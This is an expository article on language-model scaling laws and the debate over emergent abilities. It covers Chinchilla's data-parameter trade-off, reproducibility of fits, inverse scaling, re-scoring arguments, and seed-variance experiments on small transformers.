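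Gopher and Chinchilla differ in more than the split between parameters and tokens. Chinchilla used a better variant of gradient descent, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same text sources. Smaller tests by the same team showed that the new variant lowers the loss on its own, so some of the 7.6-point gain on MMLU may be due to it. Chinchilla was also trained on over four times as much text, which was more likely to include test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on its results in predicting text from public datasets. The comparison also includes only two models, with none in between.

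These differences make it uncertain how much Chinchilla gained from the new split. They do much less to justify using parameter count as a measure of scale, because ranking these models by parameters would have put the best one last.

The 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, far beyond the rule of 20. The formula predicts a loss of 1.95, almost the same as Chinchilla's, with about 22% more training compute and a ninth of the parameters. A developer may accept the extra training compute because a smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it. Controlled experiments are needed to test whether small models also catch up in practice.

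### Running short of text

If parameters and tokens should grow together, large models need a very large amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 21 trillion tokens for a model with 1 trillion parameters and 216 trillion for one with 10 trillion. Kaplan's law had implied that such models would need much less data.

Suppose a developer had 15 trillion training tokens and could not get more. The data term would stay at 0.084 whatever the model's size. Increasing the model from 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters would use ten times the compute and lower the loss by less than 0.02.

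The developer could reuse the same text, but the formula does not cover this. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) notes that the laws in use were calibrated for plentiful data and a single pass through it. Even Chinchilla's training was not quite single-pass, since it went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) summarizes experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in which repetition worked well for up to about 4 passes, and further passes brought no benefit after about 16. Adding parameters does not make up for a lack of new text either. When Kaplan and colleagues enlarged the model but kept the same small dataset, the loss on unseen text stopped improving and the model began to overfit, learning peculiarities of its training text that did not carry over to other text.

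A limited supply of text restricts how much adding parameters can help, though selecting the data better may reduce how much text is needed. Sengupta and colleagues cite work on image recognition in which error fell faster than the usual power law when models were trained on carefully chosen subsets of the data.

### How far to trust the fits

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that many did not report enough detail to be reproduced. Only 28 described how they fitted their curves, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided the scores or the saved models. Most did not check their law in any meaningful way, and only 13 trained models with more than 2 billion parameters. Sengupta and colleagues make the same complaint and add that industry laboratories often rely on private data and equipment, so outsiders cannot repeat their largest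 experiments.

Li and colleagues also refitted three sets of training results, changing one choice at a time, and every choice they tried affected the fitted law. When they used only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum at large budgets was below 18, and when they used only models with at least 22, it was above 22. The starting guess also mattered. On the reconstructed Hoffmann data, a search that started from Hoffmann's published constants ended almost exactly there, although a broader search found a better fit.

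A scaling law can also fit its own data well and still forecast badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula closely matches the original runs when fitted to all of them. When it is fitted only to the lower-compute runs, its predictions for the higher-compute runs get worse as the gap in compute widens.

All this casts more doubt on precise claims about exponents and the best split than on the basic finding. The refits give different estimates of how fast loss falls with parameters and with data, but they don't suggest that it stops falling when both increase.

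Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that much of the unreliability comes from poorly tuned hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. The team trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters under many random combinations of settings, fitted a law to the best results, and checked it on models with up to 268 million parameters. With 4 combinations per model size, no law was visible. The law was still unreliable with 16, clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate with 256.

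Small models need so much tuning because few hyperparameter settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The method of counting parameters made little difference to the scaling law, which suggests that whether to include embeddings in the count matters less when models are tuned thoroughly.

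If a researcher comparing model sizes tunes every model with the same brief search, the small models will probably fall further short of their best performance than the large ones. Part of the apparent benefit of size will then come from large models being easier to tune.

The search takes little compute, since a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one graphics processor. But forecasts far beyond the data remain risky even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs. The laws agreed near the data but diverged farther out, mainly because their estimates of the floor E differed greatly. In a comparison of two transformer designs, the one that was worse at every tested size was forecast to overtake the other eventually if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one.

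### What a lower loss means

None of these laws predicts what a model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned at the start that smooth improvement in loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared it to steady economic growth, which does not indicate the particular inventions behind it.

Loss is still a useful guide to ability when models are trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that such models have similar abilities at equal loss, even when their sizes and designs differ, and their own models fitted this pattern on a few simple benchmarks. The pattern breaks down when the training data differ. For example, two models with the same loss on ordinary web text can differ greatly at programming if only one of them trained on much code. Even when the data are the same, the pattern can't be used to predict which abilities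 will come with a loss that no model has yet reached. Researchers have tried to predict this with scaling laws for task scores, with mixed success.

The average loss over all tokens can also hide a large change in a few of them. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 0.1 to 1. The loss on those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0, but the average loss falls by only 0.00023. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random seed alone moves the loss by about 0.02, nearly ninety times as much, so a model could master arithmetic without a visible change in its loss curve.

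## Benchmark results: abilities first seen in larger models

The idea of emergent abilities came from this mismatch between a smooth loss and uneven task scores. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) collected three examples from earlier work. In three-digit addition, every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right, while the model with 13 billion got 8% and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, the smaller Gopher models stayed below 30%, a little above chance, while the full model with 280 billion parameters reached 60%. The third example is weaker, because a family of Google models wrote programs that solved the given problem 6% of the time at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, a gain of only 7 points.

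Ganguli and colleagues reasoned that a single task, like the arithmetic example above, makes up too little of a model's predictions for a jump in performance on it to show in the average loss. They did not claim to know when or why such jumps happen.

A few months later, BIG-bench introduced two measures of such jumps. Both divide a task's total improvement by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. "Breakthroughness" uses the median step, and "linearity" uses the root mean square of all the steps, which one large step can dominate. Berti and colleagues illustrate the ratio with four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the breakthroughness is 8.5 and the linearity about 2.1. Four models that improved evenly from 5 to 90% would get 3 on both. When most steps are close to zero, the median is too and breakthroughness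 becomes very large, so the measure also reflects noise in the small models' scores.

According to Berti and colleagues, the tasks with high breakthroughness included detecting figures of speech, doing a modified form of arithmetic and identifying chemical elements. The BIG-bench team noticed that the jumps in performance disappeared when the scoring gave partial credit.

### How Wei and colleagues drew their curves

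Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered published results, mainly from GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, instead of training a new series of models. They drew one curve for each model family, with each point showing one model's training compute and score. An ability on a task counted as emergent if scores were near chance in smaller models and then rose clearly in larger ones. They also applied this definition to techniques, so a prompting method counted as emergent if it was useless or harmful in small models and helpful in large ones.

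They also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by eye, and two of them agreed on every task labelled emergent. They counted 67 emergent tasks, 58 that improved smoothly and 45 on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fit none of these categories, some because they had too few examples. Sudden rises were therefore common, but most tasks did not show them. They admit that "near-random" is a matter of judgement. For example, they classed the task about chemical elements as smooth, though the BIG-bench team had singled it out as a breakthrough. No type of task stood out as especially emergent. A fairly low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, which surprised them because some of the earliest examples of emergence were arithmetic problems.

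The best-known case in the paper is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one solved example in the prompt, neither Chinchilla nor GPT-3, even at 175 billion parameters, did better than chance. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters without such a redesign.

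This is fairly good evidence for scale. The PaLM model with 62 billion parameters used about as much compute as GPT-3, and the larger PaLM model used nearly nine times more. Both PaLM models processed 780 billion tokens, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference between them. The result also shows that it is risky to conclude from a failure at one size that the method has reached its limit.

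The table gives a selection of the thresholds that Wei and colleagues list, with the next smaller model tested in each case.

| Task or technique | Family | Parameters at threshold | Training compute | Next smaller size tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, 3 digits | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.7 billion |
| Addition and subtraction, 4–5 digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13 billion |
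| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13 billion |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 7.1 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 62 billion |
| Instruction tuning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 8 billion |
| Chain-of-thought, school mathematics | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 8 billion |
| Scratchpad, 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | not stated |

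### The thresholds that surveys repeat

Zhao and colleagues put the threshold for in-context learning on three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, which matches the table. At that size, GPT-3 got only 8% of additions right. The threshold is where scores first rise above zero, and it is about a tenth of the size at which a model can add.

Their figure for instruction following, 68 billion parameters, also matches, but Wei and colleagues mention exceptions that had appeared by 2022. Another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, and human raters preferred OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to much larger models.

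Sources differ more on how large a model must be for chain-of-thought to help. Zhao and colleagues say that it helps above 60 billion parameters and more clearly above 100 billion. Wei and colleagues list 68 billion for LaMDA on mathematics and 62 billion for PaLM on a set of general questions, but their main text rounds the figure to about 100 billion parameters, at 10²³ operations. A popular summary by two of the same authors, Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), puts the threshold at 10²² operations. That would correspond to a LaMDA model with between 9 and 29 billion parameters.

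The largest discrepancy concerns the scratchpad, a method of fine-tuning a model to write out the intermediate steps of a calculation. Berti and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues for the claim that scratchpads and instruction tuning give substantial gains only in models with more than 100 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues actually list 68 billion for instruction tuning and 40 million for the scratchpad on eight-digit addition, and the second figure is 2,500 times smaller than 100 billion. The 40 million is uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper a model with 57 million parameters has exactly the same training compute. Either way, a very small model can benefit from writing out its steps if it is trained to do so on one narrow task.

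Berti and colleagues also refer readers to the paper's appendix for a list of 137 emergent abilities. The appendix lists 67 BIG-bench tasks, and the main table adds 22 other entries.

### What such curves can establish

The curves show that, in several families, the largest models could do things that smaller models could not when tested in the same way. They show much less about the shape of the rise. GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and Gopher has none between 7 and 280 billion. Accuracy on addition might have climbed steadily across such a gap or jumped somewhere inside it, and the published points would look the same.

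Each point also usually comes from a single training run. Nobody trained a second GPT-3 with a different random seed to see whether it would also reach 80%, because it would have been very expensive. With only one run per size, readers cannot separate the effect of size from chance differences between runs.

Parameters, tokens and compute also tend to rise together, though not equally in every model family. All the GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens and all the main PaLM models on 780 billion, so within those families only parameters and compute increase. Between the two largest Chinchilla models, parameters rise tenfold and tokens almost sevenfold, so the improvement on MMLU could come from either. Wei and colleagues plotted their curves against both parameters and compute and got similar shapes, as expected when the two rise together.

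Comparisons across model families are even harder to interpret. On 42 of the 67 emergent BIG-bench tasks, every family before PaLM had stayed near chance. On 14 of these 42, PaLM succeeded with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion failed despite using more compute. Greater model size therefore cannot explain PaLM's success on those 14 tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better training text, with more code and more languages, or from splitting numbers into single digits. PaLM was also trained on more tokens than GPT-3 or LaMDA.

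They rightly concluded from this that the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property of the ability". They expected better data or training to bring the ability to smaller models.

### Smaller models that pass the old thresholds

This prediction has come true to a degree that few people expected in 2022. The table compares early large models with later small ones.

| Model | Year | Parameters | MMLU | GSM8K |
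|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 43.9% | – |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 60.0% | – |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 67.6% | – |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 7 billion | 45.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 0.5 billion | 47.5% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Ministral 3 | 2025 | 3 billion | 70.7% | – |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2026 | 0.8 billion | 51.5% | 49.1% |
| Mimir v1.5 | 2026 | 1.8 billion | 67.4% | 91.7% |

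The Llama and Ministral scores come from *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). Alibaba reports the scores for its own Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues tested the last two models in *Mimir* (2026). Test conditions differ somewhat, so gaps of a few points mean little.

On MMLU, GPT-3 scored clearly above chance only at 175 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen3 model scores higher with 0.6 billion, about 290 times fewer. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, PaLM scored about 57% in 2022 with 540 billion parameters and chain-of-thought prompting. The same small Qwen3 model, also prompted to write out its steps, scored slightly higher.

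The threshold has fallen much less in training compute than in parameters. Qwen3's developers trained even the smallest model on about 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as were used for GPT-3. By the usual formula, that took 1.3 × 10²³ operations, or about two-fifths of GPT-3's total. Much of the apparent shrinking therefore comes from training smaller models on more data.

Mimir, a Danish-English model that runs the same layers several times for each token, is a more impressive case on this count. Based on the published settings, I estimate that training its first version took very roughly 10²² operations, about a thirtieth of GPT-3's, and that version already scored 57.5% on MMLU and 89.9% on GSM8K. But a much larger model, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, wrote and checked part of the training data, and the estimate leaves out that model's compute.

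Test contamination makes it harder to judge how much of the progress is real. GPT-3 finished training before either benchmark existed, whereas the developers of a 2025 model collected its training text after both had been on the web for years. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that synthetic training data can also leak test questions unless developers screen for them. About 17% of the tokens for Mimir's first version came from collections that include existing benchmark datasets, and the team wrote extra examples for the kinds of task that intermediate versions had failed, including mathematics problems with strict answer formats. The audits of what Mimir had memorised were about copyright risk, so they do not settle whether it had seen test questions.

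However, exposure to the web alone does not seem to be enough. In the Qwen team's tests, the pre-trained version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, also from 2025, scored 26.3% on MMLU and 2.2% on GSM8K. It is larger than the smallest Qwen3, yet it would have appeared below the threshold on a chart from 2022. Two models of similar size and date can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, depending on how their developers trained them.

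Test conditions can have an equally large effect. When Schneider-Kamp and colleagues tested Gemma 4 E4B, it scored 35.4% on MMLU when it answered directly and 68.6% when it reasoned first. In the same tests, the Qwen 3.5 model with 4 billion parameters scored lower on GSM8K than the one with 2 billion (60.5% against 73.7%), but the difference may not be due to their sizes.

Larger models in the same family still usually score higher. Qwen2.5's MMLU score rises from 47.5% at 0.5 billion parameters to 65.6% at 3 billion, 74.2% at 7 billion and 83.3% at 32 billion. Models now reach a given score at smaller sizes than before, and even the smallest in this family scores above chance.

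Better training can teach a small model to do school mathematics, but small models have not improved at recalling obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the smallest models of three successive Qwen generations, with 0.5 to 0.8 billion parameters, scored 17%, 11% and 14%. On the same test, NVIDIA's models scored 34% at 9 billion parameters, 45% at 30 billion and 61% at 120 billion. This is what one would expect if the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store.

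The minimum model size for step-by-step reasoning depends heavily on the task. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes models with about 1 million parameters that learned a primitive but useful form of it on puzzles with nested brackets. Such small models would be unlikely to reason in ordinary language. The figure of 60 billion parameters applies to particular models prompted to solve word problems in 2022, not to chain-of-thought reasoning in general.

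### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes eleven such tasks, including hindsight neglect, the task with the misleading bets. They came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find them. The contest received 99 submissions, and the organizers checked the candidates on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind so that no task could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. People who reviewed samples of the winning tasks agreed with at least 98% of the answers.

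In several of the winning tasks, the instruction conflicts with familiar text. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copy the mistake, while larger ones correct it more often, apparently because they have learned the normal patterns of sentences more strongly. In another, the model must write a sentence that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently. McKenzie and colleagues also attribute the larger models' errors to bad reasoning learned from the training text, misleading examples in the prompt, and easy tasks that resemble the real one. The last of these causes affected a task in which the contestants had added the word "not" to ordinary questions. If a model ignores the "not" and answers the original question, it will be wrong more often the more it knows.

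A contest that rewards people for finding tasks on which larger models do worse can show that such tasks exist, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. When Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by how performance changed with scale, only five got steadily worse, and four of those tested social bias.

Many of the contest's trends also reversed in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the eleven tasks on PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times the compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance still fell on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and simply rose on one. With one solved example in the prompt, performance no longer fell steadily on any of the four.

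They suggest, but have not tested, that a small model scores near chance because it can do neither the real task nor an easier one that resembles it. In their explanation, a medium-sized model does the easier task by mistake, and a large one can tell the two apart. The 2023 survey *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* treats the recovery in large models as a possible emergent ability and notes that GPT-4 no longer shows the decline on hindsight neglect.

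The recovery was often incomplete. On several tasks, the largest PaLM did no better than the smallest, and GPT-4 still corrected spelling mistakes that it should have copied. The left end of these curves is also somewhat doubtful, because the smallest PaLM model was trained on only 40 billion tokens, while the others were trained on 780 billion. On one task, ignoring instructions hidden in the text they were given, models instead got better and then worse.

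A benchmark's average score can look flat when larger models do better on some questions and worse on others. Suppose accuracy on easy questions rises from 40% to 50% while accuracy on an equal number of hard questions falls from 20% to 10%. The average stays at 30%. Wu and Lo (2024) argue in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that these opposing trends explain some sudden rises in performance.

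Wu and Lo tested 56 models on MMLU and divided the questions into ten groups by difficulty, counting a question as hard if models below the threshold did badly on it. They scored each model on each question as −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to the right option as a share of the total it gave to all the options offered. As compute increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began its second rise, at about the point where the overall score began to rise sharply. They found similar patterns, to varying degrees, on five BIG-bench tasks.

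One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave the right answer an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of any option. They gave 0.29 to the answer that would be correct without the "doesn't", the same mistake as in the contest.

Part of the pattern may come from sorting the questions by the models' scores. Suppose models become more confident as they grow but no more accurate. Their scores will rise on the questions they happen to get right and fall on the others, so sorting by those scores will put the first kind in the easy group and the second in the hard group. The groups would then move apart even if no model had learned anything. This could explain why the groups trend in opposite directions at first, but not why both later improve together.

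Wu and Lo also used the two trends to forecast the rise. They fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two. On MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian, this predicted the sharp improvement better than a standard S-shaped curve fitted to the overall score. However, they located each threshold by eye on charts that already showed the rise. They also chose curve shapes to suit the patterns they had seen, so their method relied on results that a forecaster in 2020 would not have had.

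## Are the jumps real? Other scores and repeated training

Most charts of emergent abilities are based on answers marked simply right or wrong, and on only one trained model of each size. Both can make steady improvement look sudden. To find out how much this matters, researchers have marked the same answers in other ways and trained the same small networks hundreds of times.

### How all-or-nothing marking can create a jump

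Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that a score can jump even when the models behind it improve smoothly. They start from the scaling laws and assume that, within a family of models, the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as the number of parameters grows. The probability p of the correct token then rises smoothly too:

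p = e^(−loss)

The next premise is that exact match requires every token to be right. If a mistake in one token makes a mistake in another no more likely, a model gets a whole answer of n tokens right with probability

exact match ≈ pⁿ

A gentler score is the token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. On average it is about n × (1 − p), so it improves in step with p. For a five-token answer, the two scores compare as follows:

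| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

An improvement from 0.2 to 0.5 adds only 3 points to exact match, while one from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 56. Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model in the top row would get about one question in 3,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 and seem to lack the ability. If the family also has few large models, the chart has no points between the low and high scores.

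Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the model has only one letter to get right. Each answer is marked either right or wrong, so on a question with two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.49 gets no marks, and a model that gives it 0.51 gets full marks. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option, only changes from 0.26 to 0.24. But a benchmark score is an average over many questions, so it jumps only if the probability of the right option passes 0.5 on many of them at about the same model size. The marking rule does not explain why that would happen.

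The argument also leaves the steepness of some rises unexplained. By the formula for exact match, the logarithm of the score is −n times the loss, so the ratio of two models' log scores equals the ratio of their losses, whatever the length of the answer. For GPT-3's three-digit addition to rise from 8% to 80% between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the loss on the digits must have fallen to about an eleventh of its earlier value. Over the same range, Kaplan's law predicts a fall of only 18% in the loss on ordinary text. GPT-3's arithmetic may have improved smoothly, but it improved far faster than its general prediction of text, and the choice of score cannot explain that difference. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument does not require the two losses to fall at the same rate, because it works for any smooth decline.

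### Re-scoring GPT-3, BIG-bench and image models

The arithmetic shows only that marking could produce the jumps. To test whether it did, Schaeffer and colleagues asked four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores for longer answers jumped as model size increased. When the team scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved steadily with size. With many more test questions, all four models scored above chance even under exact match. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

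These results undermine the claim that the smaller models had no ability at all. They are weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth, because the family had no model between 6.7 billion parameters and its largest, at 175 billion.

For other families, the team had to rely on published results. They searched BIG-bench for combinations of task, score and model family that looked emergent, using a ratio they call the emergence score:

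emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring sizes)

This is the same measure as BIG-bench's breakthroughness, and its sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. Of the 39 scores listed as preferred for BIG-bench tasks, at most 5 produced apparent emergence. The team also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, had labelled by hand. Multiple-choice marking and exact match accounted for more than 92% of the cases on that list. This percentage is informative only if the two scores are much less common in the benchmark as a whole.

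Chance may also have produced some of the cases. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families. That makes some 88,000 combinations, though they put the number at about a million. With so many combinations, a few will look like jumps because of noise alone.

They could re-score one more model family, Google's LaMDA, because BIG-bench had published its outputs. Tasks that jumped under multiple-choice scoring did not jump under the Brier score. Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks, and note that the one on Swahili proverbs had not looked emergent under the original scoring either.

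In the last test, the team tried to create emergent abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by using stricter scores. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and accuracy rose gradually with size. When they gave credit only for getting several digits in a row right, a jump appeared. With ten digits, a network that is right 70% of the time passes in about 3% of cases, and one that is right 99% of the time passes in about 90%. They got similar jumps by counting only the photographs that a network reconstructed with an error below some cut-off. These experiments show that the choice of score can make an ability look emergent, but not how often this happened in language models.

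### Objections to the re-scoring

Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. A model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is only one edit away from the correct answer, 9724, but is off by 7,000. A defender can reply that the argument requires only some sign of progress in models that appear to score zero, and that the larger test set showed such progress without using edit distance.

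A more serious problem is that edit distance can reward a model for the easy parts of a task. The two-layer multiplication model got 81% of its digits right but only 1% of eight-digit products. If its errors had been independent, it would have got about 19% of the products right (0.81⁸). Edit distance would make this model look mostly able to multiply, even though it had not learned the middle digits, which are the hard part, at all.

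Another objection is that the chart of GPT-3's results on the larger test set uses a logarithmic scale for accuracy, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up as much room as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. Berti and colleagues point out that accuracy on the longer answers climbs from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model, and they reasonably ask why this is not a jump. The scale does suit the prediction Schaeffer's team wanted to check, since the formula makes the logarithm of exact match proportional to the loss. But the chart can only show that the small models scored above zero, not that the rise at the largest model is small.

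Other critics have attributed the jumps to the horizontal axis, since most charts show model size on a logarithmic scale. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei redrew one of the 2022 charts with a linear scale and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The emergence score is also open to dispute. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer's team counted a case as emergent only if it scored above 100, although the team's paper gives no cut-off. Berti and colleagues' example of models at 5, 10, 20 and 90% scores only 8.5. On a percentage scale the range cannot exceed 100 points, so a score above 100 requires a median step of less than one point. Models at 0, 0.5, 1 and 90% would score 180. The cut-off therefore selects for flat results among the small models more than for a large leap. Berti and colleagues suggest that values from 20 upwards might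 also qualify, but their own example would still fail. The best answer to these objections is Wei's hand-labelled list, which uses no cut-off and on which emergence appeared under just 4 of the 39 scores.

Performance on some tasks jumps even when the marking gives partial credit. Wei and colleagues used every available score to mark three BIG-bench tasks in which the model writes out its answer, and all the scores rose sharply at the same point. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that two of these scores, BLEU and ROUGE, are also harsh. BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words with a reference text and multiplies the results, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. A perfect copy of the sentence "hello there general" gets zero because it contains no run of four words.

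This reply does not cover loss, which reflects every gain in probability. Wei and colleagues measured the loss of LaMDA models on six emergent tasks. In models with up to about 27 billion parameters, the loss improved while the ordinary score stayed near chance, as Schaeffer's argument requires. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss also bent sharply at the model size where the score began to rise sharply. Wei's later post highlights transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, where the bend is large. All-or-nothing marking cannot have caused that bend. It also cannot explain the abrupt learning of facts that Gu and colleagues saw in validation loss, or the jumps under continuous scores reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024).

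A smooth loss curve can also mislead, because a model's loss can fall without the model getting better at choosing the right answer. Suppose a model answering two-option questions gives the right option a probability of 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half. Its average loss is 2.31 and its Brier score is 0.49. A model that always gives both options 0.5 has better scores, with a loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25, but both models do no better than chance at picking the right answer.

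Something like this happened in LaMDA. On the three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss fell for the right and wrong options together, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses separated only at a certain size, and accuracy rose as they did. Part of the smooth progress in the small models therefore came from less extreme probabilities, and the ability to pick the right answer came later. This weakens the evidence from re-scoring LaMDA in particular, since the Brier score also improves when probabilities become less extreme.

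Another question is which score matters. Like Zhao and colleagues in their survey, Wei thinks users experience most tasks as all or nothing. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want, but they knew of no study on whether human judgement works in thresholds.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model acquiring an emergent ability to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly. Height is an obvious thing to measure, but the component steps of a long piece of reasoning may be unknown until some model has solved the problem. A score that improves gradually may therefore not be available in time to predict the sudden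 rise.

### Training the same network hundreds of times

Re-scoring uses existing models, usually one per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead asked how much retraining the same model with a different random seed would change the result. Training hundreds of large models is too expensive, so they mostly used small transformers on artificial tasks.

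In the counting task, the model gets two numbers and has to write out every number from one to the other. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and is tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, it trains on numbers of up to 35 digits and is tested on numbers of 40 digits. The answer is written backwards, and markers help the model line up the digits. The team trained 250 networks of each size for counting and 200 for addition, varying the number of layers and the width of each layer separately.

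At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters (a bimodal distribution). Some networks handled the longer problems well and others failed almost completely, though they had the same design and training settings, and hardly any scored near the average.

An invented example shows what this does to a scaling chart. Suppose that a failed run always scores zero, while larger models succeed more often and do better when they succeed:

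| Model size | Chance of success | Score if successful | Average of all runs | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 3% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 45% | 11% | 0% |
| 3 | 45% | 60% | 27% | 0% |
| 4 | 70% | 75% | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 86% | 90% |

Every column changes gradually except the last. A researcher who trains one model of each size draws one result from each row. In about 62% of the resulting charts, the score starts at zero, jumps at any one of the four steps, and then keeps climbing. In about 37%, the score falls back to zero at least once after a success. About one chart in 134 consists entirely of successes and rises evenly from 30% to 90%. The same models and training can therefore produce a sudden, ragged or smooth curve, depending on luck.

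Rosie Zhao and colleagues found all of this in their real networks. By searching through the seeds, they could pick out one series with a sharp jump and another that was almost a straight line. On addition, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more gradually. The share of networks that scored above 20% also rose gradually, as did the average score within that group, except between two and three layers.

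That exception seems to mark a minimum capacity. Below three layers, or below a certain width, practically no network learned to add longer numbers. When networks reached that size, a group of highly successful ones appeared at once. Similarly, one-layer networks of every width learned to count almost perfectly up to their training length, but all of them failed at twice that length. A certain size is therefore necessary, as it was for parity. But most runs succeed only at sizes above the minimum, so a researcher who trained one network per size would probably overestimate it. How abruptly performance changes at the minimum remains uncertain, because layers can only be added in whole numbers.

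Larger networks were not always more likely to succeed. When the team widened four-layer networks on the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered, the same U-shaped pattern seen in larger models on some of the inverse scaling tasks. Accuracy among successful networks rose throughout, so the dip came entirely from a lower chance of success.

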